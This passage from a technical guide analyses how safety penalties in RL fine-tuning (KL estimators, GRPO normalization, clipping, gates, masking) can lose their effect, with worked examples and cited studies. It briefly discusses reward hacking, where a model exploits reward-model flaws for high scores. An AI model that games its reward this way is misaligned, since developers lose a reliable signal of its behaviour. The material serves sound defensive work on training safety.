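Value clipping can slow that learning. OpenAI's code limits how far the critic's predictions can usefully move on one batch, much as PPO limits changes to the policy. With a limit of 0.2, the critic would need about 25 batches to learn a penalty of 5.

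A developer can avoid most of this by training the critic alone for a while after adding the penalty, or by raising $\lambda$ gradually.

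## KL terms

Many training runs use a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. If the starting model already refuses harmful requests, this penalty is also a safety term, because it keeps the trained model close to that behaviour. Like any other safety term, it can fail to produce a gradient. When it does produce one, it also changes how strongly every other penalty affects the model.

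### Three estimates of the same quantity

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible response, so trainers estimate the divergence from the tokens they sample. Write $\delta$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a sampled token. Three estimators are in common use, all from an informal note by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper:

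$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} - 1 + \delta$$

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true divergence. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative for a single token, and it usually varies less. k2 is slightly biased, but its average is close to the true divergence when the two policies are similar.

Suppose the reference policy breaks a rule 10% of the time and the current model breaks it 20% of the time. The true KL divergence is 0.044. The k1 estimate is 0.69 for a violation and −0.12 for a clean response, while the k3 estimates are 0.19 and 0.007, respectively. Both k1 and k3 average 0.044, and k2 averages 0.054.

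### Why the placement matters

A trainer can subtract $\beta$ times the estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. The weights affect both the estimate itself and the chance of sampling each response, so the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{KL in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]}_{\text{KL in the reward}}$$

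Each placement supplies only one part. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that an estimator can therefore measure the divergence correctly and still give the wrong gradient. The right one is $\mathbb{E}[\delta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$. Differentiating the three estimators gives:

- **k1:** $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, because the reference policy is frozen. This averages zero by the score-function identity, so all of the gradient comes from the reward part.
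- **k2:** $\nabla k_2 = \delta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is the right gradient on average, even though k2 is biased as a measurement.
- **k3:** $\nabla k_3 = (1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to the gradient of a different divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$.

The table compares the versions on the two-outcome policy, with a reference policy that violates 10% of the time. It gives each version's average gradient with respect to the violation logit. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the violation rate.

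| Estimator and placement | Current rate 20% | Current rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True KL gradient | +0.130 | −0.035 |
| k1 in the reward | +0.130 | −0.035 |
| k2 in the loss | +0.130 | −0.035 |
| k3 in the loss | +0.100 | −0.050 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.030 | +0.015 |

In the last row, the penalty is too weak at 20% and has the wrong sign at 5%, where it pushes the model further from the reference policy. Because k3 is never negative, it penalizes responses that have become rarer as well as those that have become more common, and a penalty in the reward makes a response rarer. If training had made refusals half as common, this KL penalty would make them rarer still. With k1, the penalty is negative for a response that has become rarer, which pushes its probability back up.

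### k1 in the loss

With k1 in the loss, the reference policy has no influence on the gradient at all. For one update on fresh samples, the combined gradient for each token is

$$(A - \beta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

so the developer has in effect subtracted $\beta$ from every advantage. Like an uncancelled constant penalty, this averages zero, so any value of $\beta$ amounts to no KL penalty plus noise. Raising $\beta$ to strengthen the penalty only adds more noise.

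The problem doesn't show up in the training log, because k1 is still a good measurement of the divergence. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the manual for another trainer in the TRL library, describes a logged metric for the average divergence from the reference model, which appears only when $\beta$ is nonzero. That trainer puts k1 in the reward, where it works as a penalty. But a trainer with k1 in the loss could log the same metric, and a developer who switched on $\beta$ would see a plausible curve of how far the model had moved, even though the KL term was not limiting that movement.

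Tang and Munos tried to minimize the KL divergence alone on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. With k1 in the loss, the divergence rose over time, probably because the noise made the weights drift.

### What GRPO's version optimizes

GRPO puts the k3 estimate of the KL in the loss. This restrains the model, and the restraint disappears only when the model matches the reference policy. But Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. It comes entirely from the term $e^{-\delta} - 1$, which averages zero and is included only to reduce noise in the KL estimate. Doubling that term would double the restraint without changing the average estimate.

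The two directions of the KL divergence penalize different things. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the model often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ is large when the model has nearly stopped giving responses that the reference policy gives. Papers differ on which direction they call "reverse", so the formula is more reliable than the name.

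For a whole response, the match with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ is only approximate. The loss compares the policies one token at a time, on text that the current model wrote, and Tang and Munos point out that its gradient isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. Even with k2 in the loss, each token's gradient includes only that token's log-ratio. If an early token commits the model to complying with a harmful request, the loss doesn't penalize that token for the unusual text that follows. Putting k1 in the reward does penalize it, because each token's advantage includes the log-ratios of later tokens.

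Hugging Face's GRPO documentation and most papers still present k3 in the loss as a KL penalty, and it behaves like one while the policy stays close to the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$, k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task where the divergence starts large. There, k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

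### "A Comedy of Estimators"

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with five fresh responses per prompt and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They computed advantages with RLOO, which subtracts a leave-one-out baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation.

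| Estimator | Placement | Correct average gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, with instability at 1 but not at 0.05, though the paper contradicts itself about 0.1. The stable runs performed about as well as runs with no KL penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero.

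The two stable placements did not perform equally well. At $\beta = 0.05$, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. In a shorter Qwen run at $\beta = 0.1$, doing this with either k1 or k3 also beat using k3 in the loss alone.

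Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default. The instability results support this well, but the accuracy margins are harder to interpret. Lower $\beta$ gave better accuracy with both stable placements, and training without any KL penalty worked best in a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code. The same $\beta$ can also restrain a model more with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, so some of the margin may come from a weaker restraint rather than a more accurate one. The experiments measured accuracy on mathematics, science and code, not whether the models kept refusing harmful requests.

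### Samples from an older model

These results assume that the current model generated the responses. When an older version did, none of the four placements gives the correct gradient for whole responses. With k1 in the loss, the subtracted $\beta$ no longer averages to zero, for the same reason that a flat penalty doesn't on old samples. Shah and colleagues found that when they split each batch into several updates, training became more unstable with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward, but stayed stable with k1 in the reward.

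When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on number puzzles with samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training was unstable without a KL penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. A small penalty ($\beta = 0.005$) stabilized training when k1 was in the reward or k3 was in the loss. So the penalty can be useful on old samples even when its gradient is biased.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes repairing k3 in the loss by multiplying it by the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. On fresh samples the ratio equals 1, so the value of the loss doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, supplies the missing reward part. Another repair, available in verl, logs the value of k3 but takes the gradient from k2. A third is to use k2 itself in the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024)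 attributes this recommendation to Tang and Munos, among others. All three repairs work token by token, so they still leave out each token's effect on later tokens.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty that works changes what every other penalty can achieve. For a single prompt, the ideal objective is

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

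Adding a multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward. The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

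Subtracting a per-prompt penalty $c(x)$ from every reward multiplies both the numerator for each response and $Z(x)$ by $e^{-c(x)/\beta}$. The factor cancels, so no probability changes, even with a penalty of 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, where the factor is $e^{-50}$.

A penalty on individual violations doesn't cancel. For a violating response $v$ and a clean response $s$ to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z(x)$:

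$$\frac{\pi^*(v)}{\pi^*(s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \cdot e^{(R_v - R_s)/\beta} \cdot e^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

The penalty multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. If violations bring no advantage on the task and the reference policy violates 20% of the time, the odds fall from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 600, and the violation rate falls to 0.17%.

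The task reward enters the same exponential. If violating raises the task reward from 0 to 1, the odds of the violation relative to the clean response are multiplied by $e^{(1-0.5)/0.1} = e^5$, or about 150. The odds fall only if $\lambda$ exceeds the task reward gained by violating, and the KL coefficient only determines how far they move.

### How the divergence changes the odds

The exponential belongs to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. With GRPO's k3 in the loss, and advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation, Tang and Munos give the best policy for a single choice as

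$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\nu - r(y)}$$

where $\nu$ is again the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward now appears in a denominator, and penalties suppress violations much less sharply. For $\lambda = 0.5$, equal task rewards and a reference violation rate of 20%, the two formulas give:

| β | $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ | Best violation rate, true KL | Best violation rate, k3 in the loss |
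|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000045 | 0.001% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.17% | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 13.2% | 14.0% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model stays close to the reference policy and the choice of divergence hardly matters. At $\beta = 0.1$, using k3 in the loss leaves 20 times as many violations as using the true KL. Doubling $\lambda$ at that setting would cut the violation rate about 150-fold under the true KL but only roughly in half under k3.

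*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same non-exponential optimum and puts an upper limit on the probability left outside the most rewarding strategy. In this example, the limit is $\beta$ times the reference violation rate, divided by $\lambda$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 4%, close to the actual probability of 3.4%.

A fully flexible model would reach these rates with unlimited training. In practice, progress slows long before the rate falls to 0.17%, because few groups still contain a violation.

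If the KL term is in the loss, subtracting a group mean also weakens the penalty relative to the KL term. Vojnovic and Yun show that the subtraction shrinks the reward's part of the gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ but leaves the KL term unchanged. In groups of four, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 therefore acts like 0.375, and the odds factor at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.024 instead of 0.0067, even with the correct KL gradient. If the KL term is in the reward, both terms shrink by the same factor and the odds formula still holds.

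Some trainers periodically replace the reference policy with the current model, which also changes the exponent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training to the optimum $k$ times with these resets is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Two rounds would turn $e^{-5}$ into $e^{-10}$. The same applies to a reward for violating, so resets also amplify mistakes in the reward. In the paper's experiments, though, resets gave a higher true reward than an equivalent reduction in $\beta$, so the path training takes matters as well as its endpoint.

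### When group normalization changes the balance

GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks the odds formula. Write $D_i$ for the sum of k1 over response $i$. If the KL penalty is in the reward, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(R_i - \bar{R}) - \lambda(C_i - \bar{C}) - \beta(D_i - \bar{D})}{\sigma_r}$$

All three terms have the same divisor, so the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ stays the same in every group. If the KL penalty is in the loss, the trainer adds it after the division. The safety penalty then has weight $\lambda/\sigma_r$ and the KL penalty still has weight $\beta$. For the running example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and ignoring the small effect of the KL penalty on $\sigma_r$, the ratios are:

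| Task rewards | Standard deviation | Safety-to-KL ratio, KL in the reward | Safety-to-KL ratio, KL in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.41 | 5 | 12 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 4.88 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.22 | 5 | 23 |

With KL in the loss, the same violation therefore has 23 times the weight of the KL penalty on one prompt and about equal weight to it on another. The ratio also changes during training. Vojnovic and Yun describe $\beta\sigma_r$ as the effective KL coefficient, which shrinks as the model's rewards on a prompt become more uniform. The KL penalty therefore restrains drift least on the prompts where rewards vary least.

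If the penalty is the only part of the reward that varies, $\lambda$ has no effect. Vojnovic and Yun calculate the policy that GRPO settles on with two possible responses and k3 in the loss. With a reference violation rate of 20% and $\beta = 0.1$, the violation rate ends at 0.04% in very large groups and 1.8% in groups of two, regardless of $\lambda$.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward keeps the ratio constant, but $\beta$ has no effect when all responses in a group have equal task rewards and costs. The KL penalty is then the only part of the reward that varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\beta$. For example, four such responses with $D = (10.2, 10.0, 10.0, 9.8)$ get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whether $\beta$ is 0.001 or 1. Tiny differences in drift then count as much as the difference between solving a task and failing it. With KL in the loss,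 the penalty still acts in these groups, but only at the strength the developer chose.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain a conflict in the evidence. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to put KL in the reward until libraries adopt the ratio-weighted version of k3. But Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that GRPO with KL in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they trained (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). The stable runs by Shah and colleagues used RLOO on fresh samples and Dr. GRPO on old ones, and neither method divides by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues also blame the division, because it scales the KL gradient by an amount that varies between prompts. They didn't test KL in the reward with only the division removed, so the cause isn't certain.

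Their own method normalizes the task reward first and then subtracts the KL charge from each token's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} \delta_{i,j}$$

The sum covers the current token and all later ones, so it penalizes an early token for the drift that token leads to. With this sum, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 96.1% of the problems in a standard mathematics test at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 90.2% with k3 in the loss and 91.6% without KL. Results on the smaller models were mixed. On the 4-billion-parameter model, k3 in the loss did better on both sets of AIME competition problems.

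The method keeps the division from inflating small differences in drift, but it doesn't fix the balance between the KL term and a safety penalty. If the developer includes $-\lambda C$ in the reward, the trainer still divides it by the group's standard deviation and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, so the effective ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ varies between prompts. The developer can keep this ratio constant, without inflating drift in tied groups, by putting k1 in the reward and subtracting the group mean without dividing.

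## Clipped, capped and gated penalties

Floors, caps and gates in the reward function can give a violating response the same reward as a clean one before the trainer computes any advantage. Normalization and KL terms change how much a penalty counts, but they cannot restore a difference that the reward function has removed. Ratio clipping and masking act later, in the loss, where they can discard a penalty that every earlier step preserved.

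### A floor on the total reward

A lower limit on the reward stops one extreme penalty from dominating a batch. Suppose the task reward is 0 or 1 and a violation costs 2. The table gives the total reward for four responses without a floor, with two different floors, and with each term clipped to between −1 and 1 before the trainer adds them:

| Response | No floor | Floor of −1 | Floor of 0 | Clip each term, then add |
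|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe success | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With a floor of −1, an unsafe success and an unsafe failure get the same score. That tie does little harm to safety, but the floor also removes any added penalty for further violations. An agent that solves its task and leaks a password already scores −1, so its reward doesn't drop if it also deletes the user's files.

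With a floor of 0, a violation lowers the reward by 1 if the agent succeeds and has no effect if it fails. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time whether or not it breaks the rule, a violation lowers the reward by 0.1 on average instead of 2, and raising $\lambda$ doesn't increase that reduction. In a group where every attempt fails, the penalty produces no gradient even if only one response breaks the rule.

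Clipping each term separately keeps an unsafe failure below a safe one. But it also halves the penalty, so an unsafe success now ties with a safe failure.

A floor creates no ties if it is no higher than the lowest possible total. To shrink large penalties without creating ties, a developer can compress the cost, for example by replacing $C$ with $\log(1 + C)$, which turns costs of 3 and 9 into 1.4 and 2.3.

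### Clipping before or after normalization

If the four responses in the table form one group, clipping at −1 and then applying GRPO's normalization gives both unsafe responses an advantage of −0.90, because normalization can't separate rewards that clipping has made equal. Normalizing first and then clipping the advantages to between −1 and 1 gives −0.45 for the unsafe success and −1 for the unsafe failure.

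Clipping the advantages weakens penalties on rare violations the most. If one of eight otherwise equally good responses breaks the rule, its normalized advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Clipping at −1 shrinks the gap between them from 3.02 to 1.38. If four of the eight break the rule, the advantages are −1 and +1, and clipping changes nothing. But clipping also reduces the damage when a classifier wrongly flags a single clean response.

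### Sigmoid-shaped rewards

A sigmoid compresses large rewards smoothly instead of cutting them off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use one to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a response from the starting model:

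$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the reward model's probability that the new response is better than the reference. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary offset a reward model can have on each prompt. The method can average over several reference responses, but one was enough in the experiments.

The sigmoid curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens at both ends. In the experiments, the preference probability tracked the judged quality of responses up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. The sigmoid therefore removes most of the incentive to raise scores in the unreliable range.

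Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. The win rates adjust for response length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Hard clipping may have failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the upper limit rose along with the inflated scores. A fixed upper limit on the reward reduced reward hacking in a separate run.

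PAR also prevented collapses in PPO runs with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but made little difference on Qwen3-4B. It hardly improved a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit was keeping the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

The effect was smaller with GRPO. The final win rate rose from about 52% to 62% on Llama3.1-8B but fell slightly on Qwen3-4B, from 84% to 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to a more stable critic, and GRPO has no critic. Another possible reason is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the flattening. Four responses with $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ of 4, 5, 6 and 7 have shaped rewards between 0.982 and 0.999, yet their advantages still range from −1.64 to +0.91.

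The effect of a safety penalty depends on whether the developer subtracts it before or after the sigmoid. Subtracting 1 before the sigmoid lowers the shaped reward by 0.23 for a response that scores the same as the reference, but by only 0.03 for a response that scores 4 points higher. The penalty is therefore weak on violations that the reward model scores highly, which are the ones training would otherwise reinforce. Subtracting 1 after the sigmoid puts every violating response below every clean one, because the shaped reward always lies between 0 and 1.

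### Thresholds, caps and fixed scores

Some penalties are flat by design over part of their range. *DAPO* has a penalty for overlong responses that depends on the length $|y|$:

$$P(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so every truncated response loses exactly 1. The penalty varies with length only inside the ramp. If all the responses in a group are below the ramp, or all run to the limit, the penalty cancels.

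The cap also ensures that correctness always outweighs length. DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer with the maximum length penalty still scores 0, which is higher than a wrong answer with no penalty. That is sensible for length, but a safety penalty with the same cap would always rank an unsafe response that solves the task above a safe one that fails.

Adding the length penalty to a run that already included two other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from the penalty in tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. There, the penalty gave the shortest responses of any version, which limited exploration and performance.

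Replacing a violator's reward with a fixed low score flattens the penalty further, because all violators then score the same, however severe the violation or good the response. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they gave a fixed score of −1 to responses missing a full stop. According to a code comment quoted in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they did not use the reward model's own score because the model had learned only from human judgements of responses that passed the check.

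### Gates that multiply the reward

A hard gate, like the conditioned task reward suggested earlier for harmful requests, multiplies the task reward by 1 if the response is clean and by 0 if it breaks any rule. It keeps the full ranking among clean responses and needs no $\lambda$. But it erases every difference in reward among violating responses, as the overall score did in the driving experiment.

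With task rewards of 0 and 1, a hard gate gives the same totals as the floor of 0 in the table above, so violations during failed attempts go unpenalized. With DAPO's rewards of −1 and +1, a wrong but safe answer gets −1, while a wrong and unsafe answer gets $-1 \times 0 = 0$, so breaking the rule raises the reward by 1. A gate therefore needs task rewards that are never negative.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, make the case for a graded gate in their method GR3, which discourages long responses. For a response of length $\ell_i$ in a group with average length $\bar{\ell}$, the reward is

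$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

The GR3 paper argues that under an additive length penalty, a model can gain by writing less even when it fails the task. Suppose four failed responses have lengths of 100, 100, 300 and 300 tokens. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, an additive penalty proportional to length gives the two shorter responses advantages of +1 and the two longer ones −1, however small the penalty's coefficient. Under GR3, all four rewards are zero, so all four advantages are zero too.

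The general formula shows the same thing. Writing $\mu$ for a group mean, the centred reward under GR3 is

$$R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, S)$$

The length difference $S - \mu_S$ is multiplied by $R$, so it counts fully when the task reward is 1 and not at all when the reward is 0. An additive penalty gives it the same weight in both cases.

Li and colleagues found that additive penalties quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward at every coefficient they tried. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GR3 reached 60.1% on AIME 2024 using an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO. In chat training, GR3 kept Qwen3-8B's responses at about their original length, while GRPO doubled it. GR3 also scored slightly higher on one chat benchmark. For the chat runs, the researchers first passed the reward through a sigmoid like PAR's,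 which kept it positive.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, GR3 is equivalent to an additive penalty that applies only to correct answers. For continuous rewards, the additive version needs a threshold above which the penalty applies. Every threshold Li and colleagues tried led to overly short responses and lower task rewards than plain GRPO.

When all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards under GR3 differ only because of length, so some correct answers must get negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is. Li and colleagues discard these groups.

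The argument for a multiplicative penalty carries over only partly to safety. When every attempt fails, an additive safety penalty can give an agent a higher advantage for doing nothing, and a multiplicative penalty would prevent this. But a failed attempt that leaks a password still does harm, while a long failed answer is only wasteful. The same difference in reward that favors safe inactivity also penalizes unsafe failure, so the multiplicative penalty removes both effects.

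A developer who cares more about unsafe failures can combine the two forms:

$$r = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[C = 0] - \lambda C$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[C = 0]$ is 1 for a clean response and 0 otherwise. If task rewards are never negative, every violating response scores below every clean one and worse violations score lower, but the incentive to do nothing returns.

### Ratio clipping after a penalty

PPO and GRPO can also stop applying a penalty after they have computed it. Write $\rho$ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For each token, the trainer maximizes

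$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of −1, three values of the ratio give:

| Ratio | $\rho A$ | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers its probability |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers its probability |

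Once a penalized token's probability has fallen by more than 20%, the minimum is a constant, so the token contributes no further gradient in that batch. A larger $\lambda$ may bring the probability to that limit sooner, but doesn't change the limit. AdamW's running average of earlier gradients can still carry the probability somewhat lower.

The ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so clipping slows a penalty but doesn't cancel it permanently. If each batch lowers a token's probability just to the clipping limit, going from 90% to 1% takes about 20 batches.

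Some penalized tokens contribute no gradient even the first time the trainer uses them. DAPO splits each batch into 16 updates. If the first 15 lower a token's probability by more than 20%, a violating response in the last update adds no gradient through that token.

The upper limit restricts rare safe behaviour more tightly. If a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 1%, training stops pushing it up once it reaches 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room, but keeps the lower limit at 0.8. It argues that a wider lower range would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero and make the samples less varied.

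Other settings change which penalties survive:

- Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of training configurations from published work, gives $\varepsilon = 10$ for DeepSeek-R1. The lower limit is then −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, so clipping never stops a penalty.
- The configuration for INTELLECT-2, a model trained on computers in many locations, adds an upper limit of 4 for negative advantages. A penalized token that has become more than four times as likely since sampling gets no gradient. This makes training more stable, but it removes the penalty where the probability has risen most.
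- SAPO, a method from the Qwen team that Hugging Face also documents, replaces the hard limit with a smooth one. At its default setting, a penalized token with a ratio of 0.7 keeps 98% of the gradient it would have without clipping.

PyTorch's reinforcement learning library has an option that compares the model with the reference policy and removes a token from the loss when half its squared log-ratio exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this removes tokens that are more than 2.7 times as likely under the model as under the reference, or less than 1/2.7 times as likely. If training has raised a violating token's probability from 10% under the reference to 30%, the token is removed, so a penalty can no longer directly lower its probability.

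### Masked responses

Masking removes a whole response from the loss. DAPO masks responses that hit the length limit, on the grounds that penalizing sound reasoning for running out of space confuses the model. Masking them raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Unsloth, another open-source training library, has the option off by default, according to its *Advanced RL Documentation*.

The mask removes every penalty on the response, including any safety penalty. If a model writes instructions for a weapon and then rambles until it reaches the length limit, the response produces no gradient against the instructions.

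If the trainer computes the group mean before masking, a little of the penalty's effect remains, because a violation still raises the advantages of the clean responses. In the earlier two-outcome example with mean-centring, if the trainer masks every violating response, the fraction of the penalty's average push that remains equals the violation rate, so only a hundredth remains at a rate of 1%. If the trainer drops masked responses before computing the mean, none of it remains.

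Hugging Face's configuration for DAPO turns on both the mask and the overlong penalty. The penalty takes a full point of reward from truncated responses, but the mask excludes them from the loss. The penalty therefore directly affects only responses that finish within the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

Masking also lets truncated responses escape penalties, so training discourages violations only in responses that finish. *VL Norm* found that masking gave the longest responses of the versions it compared, probably because overlong responses escaped any penalty. A developer can keep the benefit of masking by applying it only to truncated responses that a safety classifier hasn't flagged.

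A penalty can also be lost when the reward function returns no value. The code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* lets a reward function return `None` when it doesn't apply to a response, and leaves that function out of the response's total. If a safety classifier returns `None` because it can't parse an output, an unsafe response that completes the task scores 1, its full task reward, instead of −1. Random failures only weaken the penalty, but if the classifier fails mainly on garbled or very long text, training favours unsafe answers in that form.

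## How to test whether a safety term changes the update

The code that turns rewards into advantages is ordinary arithmetic, so a developer can test a penalty before training. The five tests below start with one that takes a few seconds on a laptop and end with one that requires several training runs. Tracking how often rewards vary within groups and training at several penalty weights are established practice. The other three follow from the algebra: feeding made-up rewards to the advantage code, recomputing advantages without the penalty, and comparing split-half gradients.

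### What standard logs leave out

Trainers already log a mean and a standard deviation for each reward function. According to Swift's *GRPO*, its manual for group-based training, both cover all completions in the batch, so the deviation mixes two kinds of variation:

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 = \text{average of } \sigma_{\text{group}}^2 + \text{variance of the group means}$$

With a group-mean baseline, a penalty can train the model only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the code subtracts 5 from the reward of every response to half the prompts. The penalty term then averages 0 in half the groups and −5 in the other half, so its logged standard deviation is 2.5, even though it contributes nothing to any advantage.

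The metric `reward_std` is calculated from the total reward, but the method depends on the library and version. Swift computes it within each group and then averages across groups. An earlier Hugging Face manual defined it the same way, but the current one defines it over the full batch. If the model solves the task in half of each group's responses, a run with the penalty of 5 would log 0.5 under the earlier definition and 2.55 under the current one.

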